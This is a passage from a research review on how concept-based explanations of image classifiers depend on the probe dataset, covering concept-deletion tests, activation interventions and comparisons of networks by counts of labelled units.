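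The comparison also favours the scene classes, because the scene classifier was trained as a whole on a large collection of labelled scenes, while each concept had only a linear classifier and needed only a little over ten positive images to be included. A fairer test would train linear classifiers for the scene classes on equally few images.

The result is still a good reason to doubt an explanation based mostly on one concept the network can barely recognise. It is less useful for choosing between two probe datasets, because a concept's learnability also depends on the dataset. For example, the concept vector for "rock" separated images better in ADE20k than in Pascal.

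### Removing a concept from the image

An intervention changes the concept and, as far as possible, nothing else. In the example of the model that detects nightstands and ignores lamps, the regression weight on "lamp" changed sign between two datasets. If we erased the lamps from the photographs, the "bedroom" score would stay the same in both datasets, correctly showing that the model doesn't use lamps.

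*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) automates the removal of concepts from images. A language model that can process images names the concepts in a picture, a segmentation model outlines them, and an inpainting model erases them one at a time and fills the gap with plausible background. On 15,380 Broden images, erasing a concept lowered a ResNet18's confidence in its original prediction by 51.8% on average, and erasing the most influential concept in each image lowered it by 95.9%. In a separate test on CLIP, removing one influential concept reduced accuracy from 69% to 23%, and removing three reduced it to 7%.

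The concepts alone probably don't account for the full size of these drops. If confidence rises after an edit, Russo and colleagues count the change as zero, so even random fluctuations would produce a positive average. They also allow an edit to cover up to 99% of the picture, and erasing a large part of any photograph removes a lot of information. Their main experiments don't include erasing random regions of the same size for comparison. They do show that the edited images as a group closely resemble the originals, so visible editing artefacts are an unlikely cause of the drops.

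*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) removed the ten most influential concepts from CLIP's representation of each image, which changed the predicted class for 845 of 5,000 images (16.9%). As a control, it removed ten random concepts, which changed the class for only 70 (1.4%). The influential concepts clearly matter more, but part of the gap could arise because removing a random concept changes the representation less.

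D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, controlled for this in six networks that detect unusual events in surveillance video. They described each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, then regenerated the network's input with part of the graph missing. Removing the parts that lead to an outcome changed the scores of all six networks far more than removing the same number of random parts, although both removals changed the input by about the same amount.

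Even this result depended on how D'Amicantonio and Bondarev had trained their tool. One training objective pushes the description of a video away from the version without its outcomes. When they left this objective out, the two kinds of removal became indistinguishable. They therefore claim only that the change in score measures how much the score depends on what the graph describes, not the removal of a concept.

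Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether because it is often unclear how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and because the edited inputs may be so unlike real ones that the model reacts unpredictably. The choice of test can also change which method looks better. A deletion test had favoured HU-MCD over MCD, but SURF agreed only when the explanations had few concepts and favoured MCD when they had many. These are serious objections to crude edits such as grey patches. When explanations conflict, though, deletion can test whether the model uses the named object. SURF can't, because a good reconstruction of the scores doesn't establish that the model uses it.

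### Removing a concept inside the network

Researchers can also remove a concept from the activations. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One is to reduce the concept's coefficient and rebuild the activations from all the concepts, which loses some information. The other is to subtract the part of the activations $a$ that lies along the concept vector $w$, scaled to length 1:

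$$a' = a - (a \cdot w)\, w .$$

In the layer before the class scores, this changes the score of a class with weights $g$ by $-(a \cdot w)(g \cdot w)$.

This makes the test depend on the probe dataset that produced $w$. For example, a layer with two activations, $a = (2, 1)$, and class weights $g = (0.3, 0.9)$ gives a score of 1.5. If one dataset gives "sofa" the vector (0.8, 0.6), removing that direction lowers the score by 1.72. If another dataset gives it (−0.6, 0.8), removing that direction raises the score by 0.22. The first result suggests that sofas count for the class, and the second that they count slightly against it. Each result is correct for the direction removed, but neither establishes which direction represents sofas. The real "sofa" vectors from ADE20k and Pascal are also almost at right angles, so removing them could give conflicting results in the same way.

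Editing the photographs avoids this problem because the outline of the sofa determines what is removed. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) combines the two approaches. It first finds concepts whose removal inside the network changes the prediction, such as "sea" and "freight" for a ship, and then uses an image generator to edit them out of the picture. It also tries several replacements for the sea, which is sensible because a network may react to the replacement.

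For neuron labels, the equivalent test is to set the unit's activation to zero. In the penultimate layer, this lowers each class's score by the unit's original activation times its weight for that class, and the weights don't depend on any probe dataset. If unit 239 had large weights for stables and small ones for recreation rooms, "horse" would be a more plausible label than "pool table". Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report these weights, which would only show which scenes the unit supports. It might support stables by detecting something other than horses.

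None of these intervention studies compares explanations from two probe datasets. The toy example by Piratla and colleagues comes closest, but its right answer came from the design of the training data, not from an intervention.

An intervention study can give different answers on two datasets, because the average effect of removing a concept depends on the images. In the earlier example, the model's score rises by 1 only when a picture contains both a bed and a lamp. Removing the bed lowers the score by 1 if there is a lamp and has no effect otherwise, so the average effect depends on how many of the pictures have lamps, just as the regression weight did. Intervening corrects the false weight on "lamp" in the nightstand example, but here the two averages can differ and both be correct, each for its own set of images. Reporting the effect separately for pictures with and without lamps would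 give the same result in both datasets.

### Choosing a probe dataset close to the training data

Several results support the advice of Ramaswamy and colleagues to choose a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. CLIP-Dissect named the units of ImageNet-trained models best when it used ImageNet images, and people found explanations of a bird classifier far more relevant when the explanations came from bird photographs. In the toy example by Piratla and colleagues, the methods correctly gave positive importance to red and green, and zero or negative importance to blue and white, when the probe images had the same mix of colours as the training images. The methods made errors when the mix changed.

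But probe images that closely match the training data can also hide what the model relies on. Piratla and colleagues trained one of their classifiers on images with the letter U on every car and a Z on every plane. In probe images with the same pattern, "U" and "car" always occur together, so a regression on human labels can't separate the effect of the letter from that of the car. Pictures of cars with a Z could separate the two, but a perfectly matched dataset contains none.

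The advice is also hard to follow because so few datasets have concept labels, although machine-made labels help. Labelling the original training images may not solve the problem, as Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that this may lead to overfitting.

Matching the training data may be the wrong goal if the model is deployed on different data. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be used only for images from the same distribution as its probe dataset. Suppose a company uses the Places365 classifier to sort its customers' family photographs. Many of the bedroom pictures will show a child or a dog on a bed, as Pascal's do, so an explanation based on Pascal might predict the classifier's behaviour better than one based on ADE20k, even though ADE20k appears to be closer to the training data. The company would do best to probe the model with its customers' photographs, and to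 add training-like images if it also wants to know what the model originally learned.

Retraining the model's last layer could help researchers choose a probe dataset because it requires no concept labels. They could retrain the layer on several candidate datasets, using the same number of images from each, and test each new layer on photographs from the place where the model will be used. The dataset whose layer best matches the original model's predictions on those photographs would be a good candidate for concept labelling.

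## What probe-dataset dependence means for comparing models

Researchers also use concept-based explanations to compare models, often by counting how many units in each network get a neuron label. Using one probe dataset gives every network the same images and vocabulary, but the dataset can still suit one model better than another, so a different dataset might rank them differently.

### Two models and two datasets

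The table below uses invented numbers. It shows how many units get a label in two networks of the same size.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 120 | 60 | 90 |
| Model B | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Average | 110 | 70 | 90 |

A researcher with only dataset 1 would conclude that A is easier to interpret, and one with only dataset 2 would conclude the opposite.

The model effect is the difference between the row averages, which is zero here. The dataset effect is the difference between the column averages, so dataset 1 yields 40 more labels per model. The rest is the interaction between model and dataset. Without it, both models would have 110 labels on dataset 1 and 70 on dataset 2. Instead, A's lead over B changes from +20 to −20, so the interaction is

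$$(120 - 100) - (60 - 80) = 40 .$$

Using the same dataset for both models removes the dataset effect from the comparison, because that effect is the same for both. The interaction between model and dataset remains, and in this example it accounts for the whole lead on either dataset. Using a different dataset for each model is worse. A leads by 40 if A gets dataset 1 and B gets dataset 2, and B leads by 40 if the datasets are swapped.

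All four counts in the table could be correct. Suppose that A has 120 units that detect furniture and 60 that detect animals, while B has 100 and 80. If dataset 1 labels only furniture and dataset 2 only animals, we get the counts in the table. A then has more furniture detectors, but it doesn't follow that A is more interpretable. Nor do the tied averages show that the models are equally interpretable, because the averages depend on the choice of datasets. With two furniture datasets and one animal dataset, A would average 100 and B about 93.

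An interaction doesn't always change the models' order. If B had only 50 labelled units on dataset 2, A's lead would shrink from 20 to 10, but A would still have 20% more labelled units than B on both datasets.

### Network Dissection's comparisons on Broden

In 2017, Bau and colleagues compared networks by their "unique detectors", the number of different concepts that label units in the last convolutional layer, so ten units labelled "bed" count once. They used Broden as the probe dataset and an IoU threshold of 0.04 for every network. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and networks trained on Places had more than networks trained on ImageNet. The order stayed the same at other IoU thresholds, but they didn't test whether it would with other probe images.

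Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, added DenseNet, which came second. They also divided each count by the number of units in the layer, which put VGG first. They prefer the plain count because it better reflects the range of concepts, though they acknowledge that it might favour large networks. The ratio has the opposite bias, since ResNet-152 has 2,048 units in this layer and Broden has 1,197 concepts, so ResNet's ratio could not exceed 58% even with a detector for every concept.

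When Zhou and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and simplified the layers after it, the number of unique detectors rose substantially, while accuracy barely changed. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units made no significant difference. Layer width may therefore explain part of ResNet's lead over AlexNet, but probably not all of it.

The lead of Places-trained models over ImageNet-trained models in unique detectors could partly reflect the use of Broden as the probe dataset. All 468 of Broden's scene labels come from ADE20k, and *Two Stream Scene Understanding on Graph Embedding* (2023) says that ADE20k's images cover the scene categories of the SUN and Places databases. ImageNet, by contrast, has many classes for individual dog breeds. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that more than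 146 of 2,048 neurons in a ResNet50v2 have the label "dog". Such a group would count as only one unique detector under Broden's labels, but might count as dozens if the labels included breed names.

Bau and colleagues suggest instead that learning to recognise scenes may produce more object detectors because a scene contains several objects. Both explanations could be right, and a second probe dataset with more objects and fewer scenes would help to separate them.

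Zhou and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in classification accuracy when they trained simple classifiers on each network's activations. Networks trained on Places did better on two scene datasets, and networks trained on ImageNet did better on Caltech-256, an object dataset. This makes an interaction plausible, but it doesn't show that the count of unique detectors would reverse too.

Broden may also make a network with many specialised units look less interpretable than one with broader units. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects the legs of wooden stools. It would overlap only a little with "chair" and might not count as a detector.

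### Comparisons within one architecture

Some of the 2017 comparisons avoid the problem of network size by using only AlexNet or close variants of it. Bau and colleagues kept Broden as the probe dataset and compared AlexNets trained on labelled images with AlexNets trained on tasks that need no human labels, such as solving image puzzles or colouring grey photographs. The network trained on Places365 had the most unique detectors. The networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The gap in unique detectors might therefore shrink, or even reverse, on a probe dataset that labels only textures.

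Bau and colleagues also trained the same AlexNet three more times from different random starting weights. The number of detectors was similar each time, but adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, reduced it significantly. These repeats make the batch normalisation result the most convincing of the 2017 comparisons. However, they only measure how much the count varies between training runs, not how much it would vary with other probe images.

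Most of the architecture comparisons lack such repeats. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of similar methods for language models, notes that some researchers limit their conclusions to the trained models they tested, not architectures in general. It adds that comparisons often confound models with their training data. Network Dissection partly avoids this confound by comparing several architectures trained on the same images.

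Even a real difference in the count may not mean that one network represents fewer concepts. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of an AlexNet layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. The rotation loses no information, and a network that reverses it before the next layer makes the same predictions. The count therefore depends both on whether the network represents concepts and on whether those concepts line up with single units. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lowers the count by making such rotations easier during training.

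### Before and after fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) an ImageNet AlexNet on Places and a Places AlexNet on ImageNet, and labelled the last convolutional layer with Broden before and after. Of the 256 units, 139 kept their label when the network went from ImageNet to Places, and 135 did in the other direction. Of the 117 units that changed from ImageNet to Places, 47 had old and new concepts with a similar shape, 31 with a similar texture and 18 with similar colours. Another 13 changed to a similar type of object, and 8 showed no clear pattern. One unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and two other dog units changed to horses and cows.

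Because the probe dataset was fixed, all 117 label changes must come from changes in the network. Some may be trivial, since a tiny change in the weights can change a unit's label when its top two concepts have almost the same IoU. Zhou and colleagues don't report how much higher each winning label's IoU was than the runner-up's.

The number of changes also depends on the probe dataset's concept vocabulary. A dataset without animals would miss the change from dogs to horses, and one with separate labels for dog breeds might show changes in units labeled "dog" at both checkpoints. A different probe dataset could therefore give a very different share of unchanged units for the same two checkpoints.

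*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* uses a newer method to group neurons into broad categories and compare each category's share between networks. In the last layer, VGG-16 had relatively more high-level concepts than the shallower VGG-13, and ResNet50v2 had more than the less extensively trained ResNet50. The caption that reports these results doesn't name the probe images. Comparing shares avoids the direct effect of layer size, but the shares still depend on which concepts the method can find with the probe images.

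Thresholds can also complicate a comparison. *From Colors to Classes*, which uses CLIP-Dissect, gives each network its own threshold for an acceptable label. For one of its vision transformers, called CLIP, the average threshold is 0.17, and an average of 309 neurons exceed it. If another network has a different threshold, the two counts aren't directly comparable, even with the same images and vocabulary. A single threshold might also be unfair if one network's scores tend to be higher for reasons unrelated to the quality of its labels. Reporting the counts at several thresholds would help.

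### A case in which the network and the dataset both changed

Concept Induction, another method for labelling units, divides images into those that activate a unit strongly and those that barely activate it. It then searches a hierarchy of concepts derived from Wikipedia for a description that fits the first group and not the second. Researchers then download pictures of the concept from Google Images and confirm the label if at least 80% of the pictures activate the unit.

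Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, used this method with SUN2012, a collection of scene photographs, and confirmed labels for 32 of 64 units. An earlier study with ADE20k had confirmed 19. But the studies also differed in architecture and training data. The earlier one used a ResNet50V2, while Sen Sarma and colleagues used an InceptionV3 that they fine-tuned on ten scene classes from SUN2012. The difference of 13 units could come from the probe dataset, the architecture, the training data or a combination.

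Sen Sarma and colleagues wanted to know whether Concept Induction works beyond ADE20k, and their result suggests that it does. The result doesn't show that InceptionV3 is easier to interpret or that SUN2012 is a better probe dataset, because the two studies fill only two diagonally opposite cells of the two-by-two table.

Sen Sarma and colleagues could easily have added another comparison. They had also fine-tuned a ResNet50V2 on SUN2012, but they analysed only InceptionV3 because it was the most accurate. If the ResNet50V2 had also reached about 32 confirmed units, the architecture would probably not explain the difference, whereas a count near 19 would have made it the likely explanation. Separating the effect of the training images from that of the probe images would also require labelling each network's units with images from the other collection.

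The count also depends on the rules. Six of the 32 units have the label "snowy_mountain", and Network Dissection, which counts different labels rather than units, would give 24. The 80% rule doesn't require a unit to be inactive on other pictures, so it favours networks whose units are active most of the time. A separate statistical test compared activations on pictures of the concept with those on other pictures, and found no significant difference for three of the 32 units. One of these has the label "field", with a median activation of 0.98 on pictures of fields and 0.73 on other pictures.

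### Studies that cross models with datasets

A study can show whether the ranking of models depends on the probe dataset only if it explains at least two models with at least two datasets each. No published study seems to have done this for concept-based explanations and reported whether the ranking stayed the same. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested each method on a single model. Van der Ben and colleagues explained two language models with four text collections, but they examined whether individual features kept their descriptions and scores, and did not rank the models.

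The closest example tests factual knowledge instead of concepts. In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) asked 16 language models to fill in missing words in ten datasets. Some datasets use a fixed template, such as a name followed by "born" and a blank. Others use natural sentences, such as a Wikipedia sentence that mentions where and when the person was born. Two of the fact collections, Google-RE and T-REx, come in both forms, so only the wording differs between them.

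Average accuracy was much lower with templates than with natural sentences, falling from 9.4% to 2.5% on Google-RE and from 21% to 11% on T-REx. The order of the models changed too. On Google-RE, a small biomedical model called Bioformer fell from 7th with natural sentences to 15th with templates, while RoBERTa-base, a general model, rose from 12th to 7th.

The effect of model size also depended on the probe sentences. With natural sentences, the larger version of a model always scored higher than the smaller one, but with templates, RoBERTa-base outperformed RoBERTa-large on Google-RE, and ALBERT-base outperformed its larger version on two biomedical datasets. A researcher who had used only natural sentences might have concluded that larger models store more facts.

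The top of the ranking was more stable. PubMedBERT, which was trained only on biomedical text, ranked first on the biomedical datasets, and BERT-large usually ranked first on the general ones. But PubMedBERT ranked about sixth at best on the general datasets, so even which model ranks first depends on the subject. Shaier and colleagues suggest that the scores differ partly because of vocabulary, since biomedical models may have rare chemical and gene names in theirs.

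Some of the changes in rank may be noise. Google-RE has about 6,100 template prompts, so an accuracy of 2.5% has a standard error of roughly 0.2 percentage points if the prompts are independent. Models in the middle of the ranking could easily be that close together. BERT-large's accuracy on T-REx fell from 72% to 30%, which is far too much to be noise.

### Conditions for a sound comparison

A comparison of models should use the same images, vocabulary and labeling rules for every model. Otherwise, a dataset effect can look like a difference between models, as in the Concept Induction case. The images should also be equally new to all the models, because a model may respond unusually to pictures from its own training set. Shaier and colleagues took this precaution with their new biomedical dataset by using only texts published after the newest biomedical model.

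Using the same images also reduces noise. Suppose that each model's count of labelled units would vary with a standard deviation of 8 if someone collected the probe dataset again. With a separate sample for each model, the difference between the counts has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8^2 + 8^2}$, or 11.3. With the same images, some of the luck affects both models alike. If the two counts have a correlation of 0.7, the standard deviation falls to

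$$\sqrt{8^2 + 8^2 - 2 \times 0.7 \times 8 \times 8} \approx 6.2 .$$

A lead of 20 units is then 3.2 standard deviations instead of 1.8. A researcher can estimate this noise by bootstrapping the probe images, as Yan and colleagues did, and scoring both models on each resample. The researcher has to do this for the specific models being compared, because one network's labels may be less stable than another's. A claim about an architecture, rather than one trained network, also requires several training runs.

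The ranking of the models should also hold on a different kind of probe dataset. Comparing two random halves of ADE20k would test only for sampling noise. If the ranking seems to reverse, the researcher can call the reversal real only if each model's lead exceeds the noise on the dataset where it leads.

The table shows which of these conditions the main comparisons meet.

| Comparison | Same images, vocabulary and thresholds | Repeats | Second probe dataset |
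|---|---|---|---|
| Architectures (Bau and colleagues) | yes | none for most networks | no |
| Places and ImageNet training (Bau and colleagues) | yes | none for most networks | no |
| Batch normalisation (Bau and colleagues) | yes | three extra training runs | no |
| Fine-tuning (Zhou and colleagues) | yes | none | no |
| ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3 (Sen Sarma and colleagues) | no | none | each network had a different one |

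None of these comparisons meets all the conditions. The batch normalisation result comes closest and probably holds for AlexNet on Broden. The fine-tuning study shows that many labels changed, but the exact share applies only to Broden. The ranking of the architectures holds for the plain count but not for the ratio, and Places' lead over ImageNet may depend on Broden's many scenes. The two Concept Induction counts don't support any ranking of the networks.

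The 2017 comparisons would be fairly easy to check because Broden already contains images from two suitable datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. A researcher could score the same networks on each set of images separately, using only concepts labeled in both. Zhou and colleagues, who built ADE20k, describe its scenes as diverse and those of Pascal-Context as focused mainly on 20 object classes. If the Places networks led on both sets, their advantage would be more credible. If they led only on the ADE20k images, separate counts for scenes, furniture, animals and other categories would be more informative than a single ranking.
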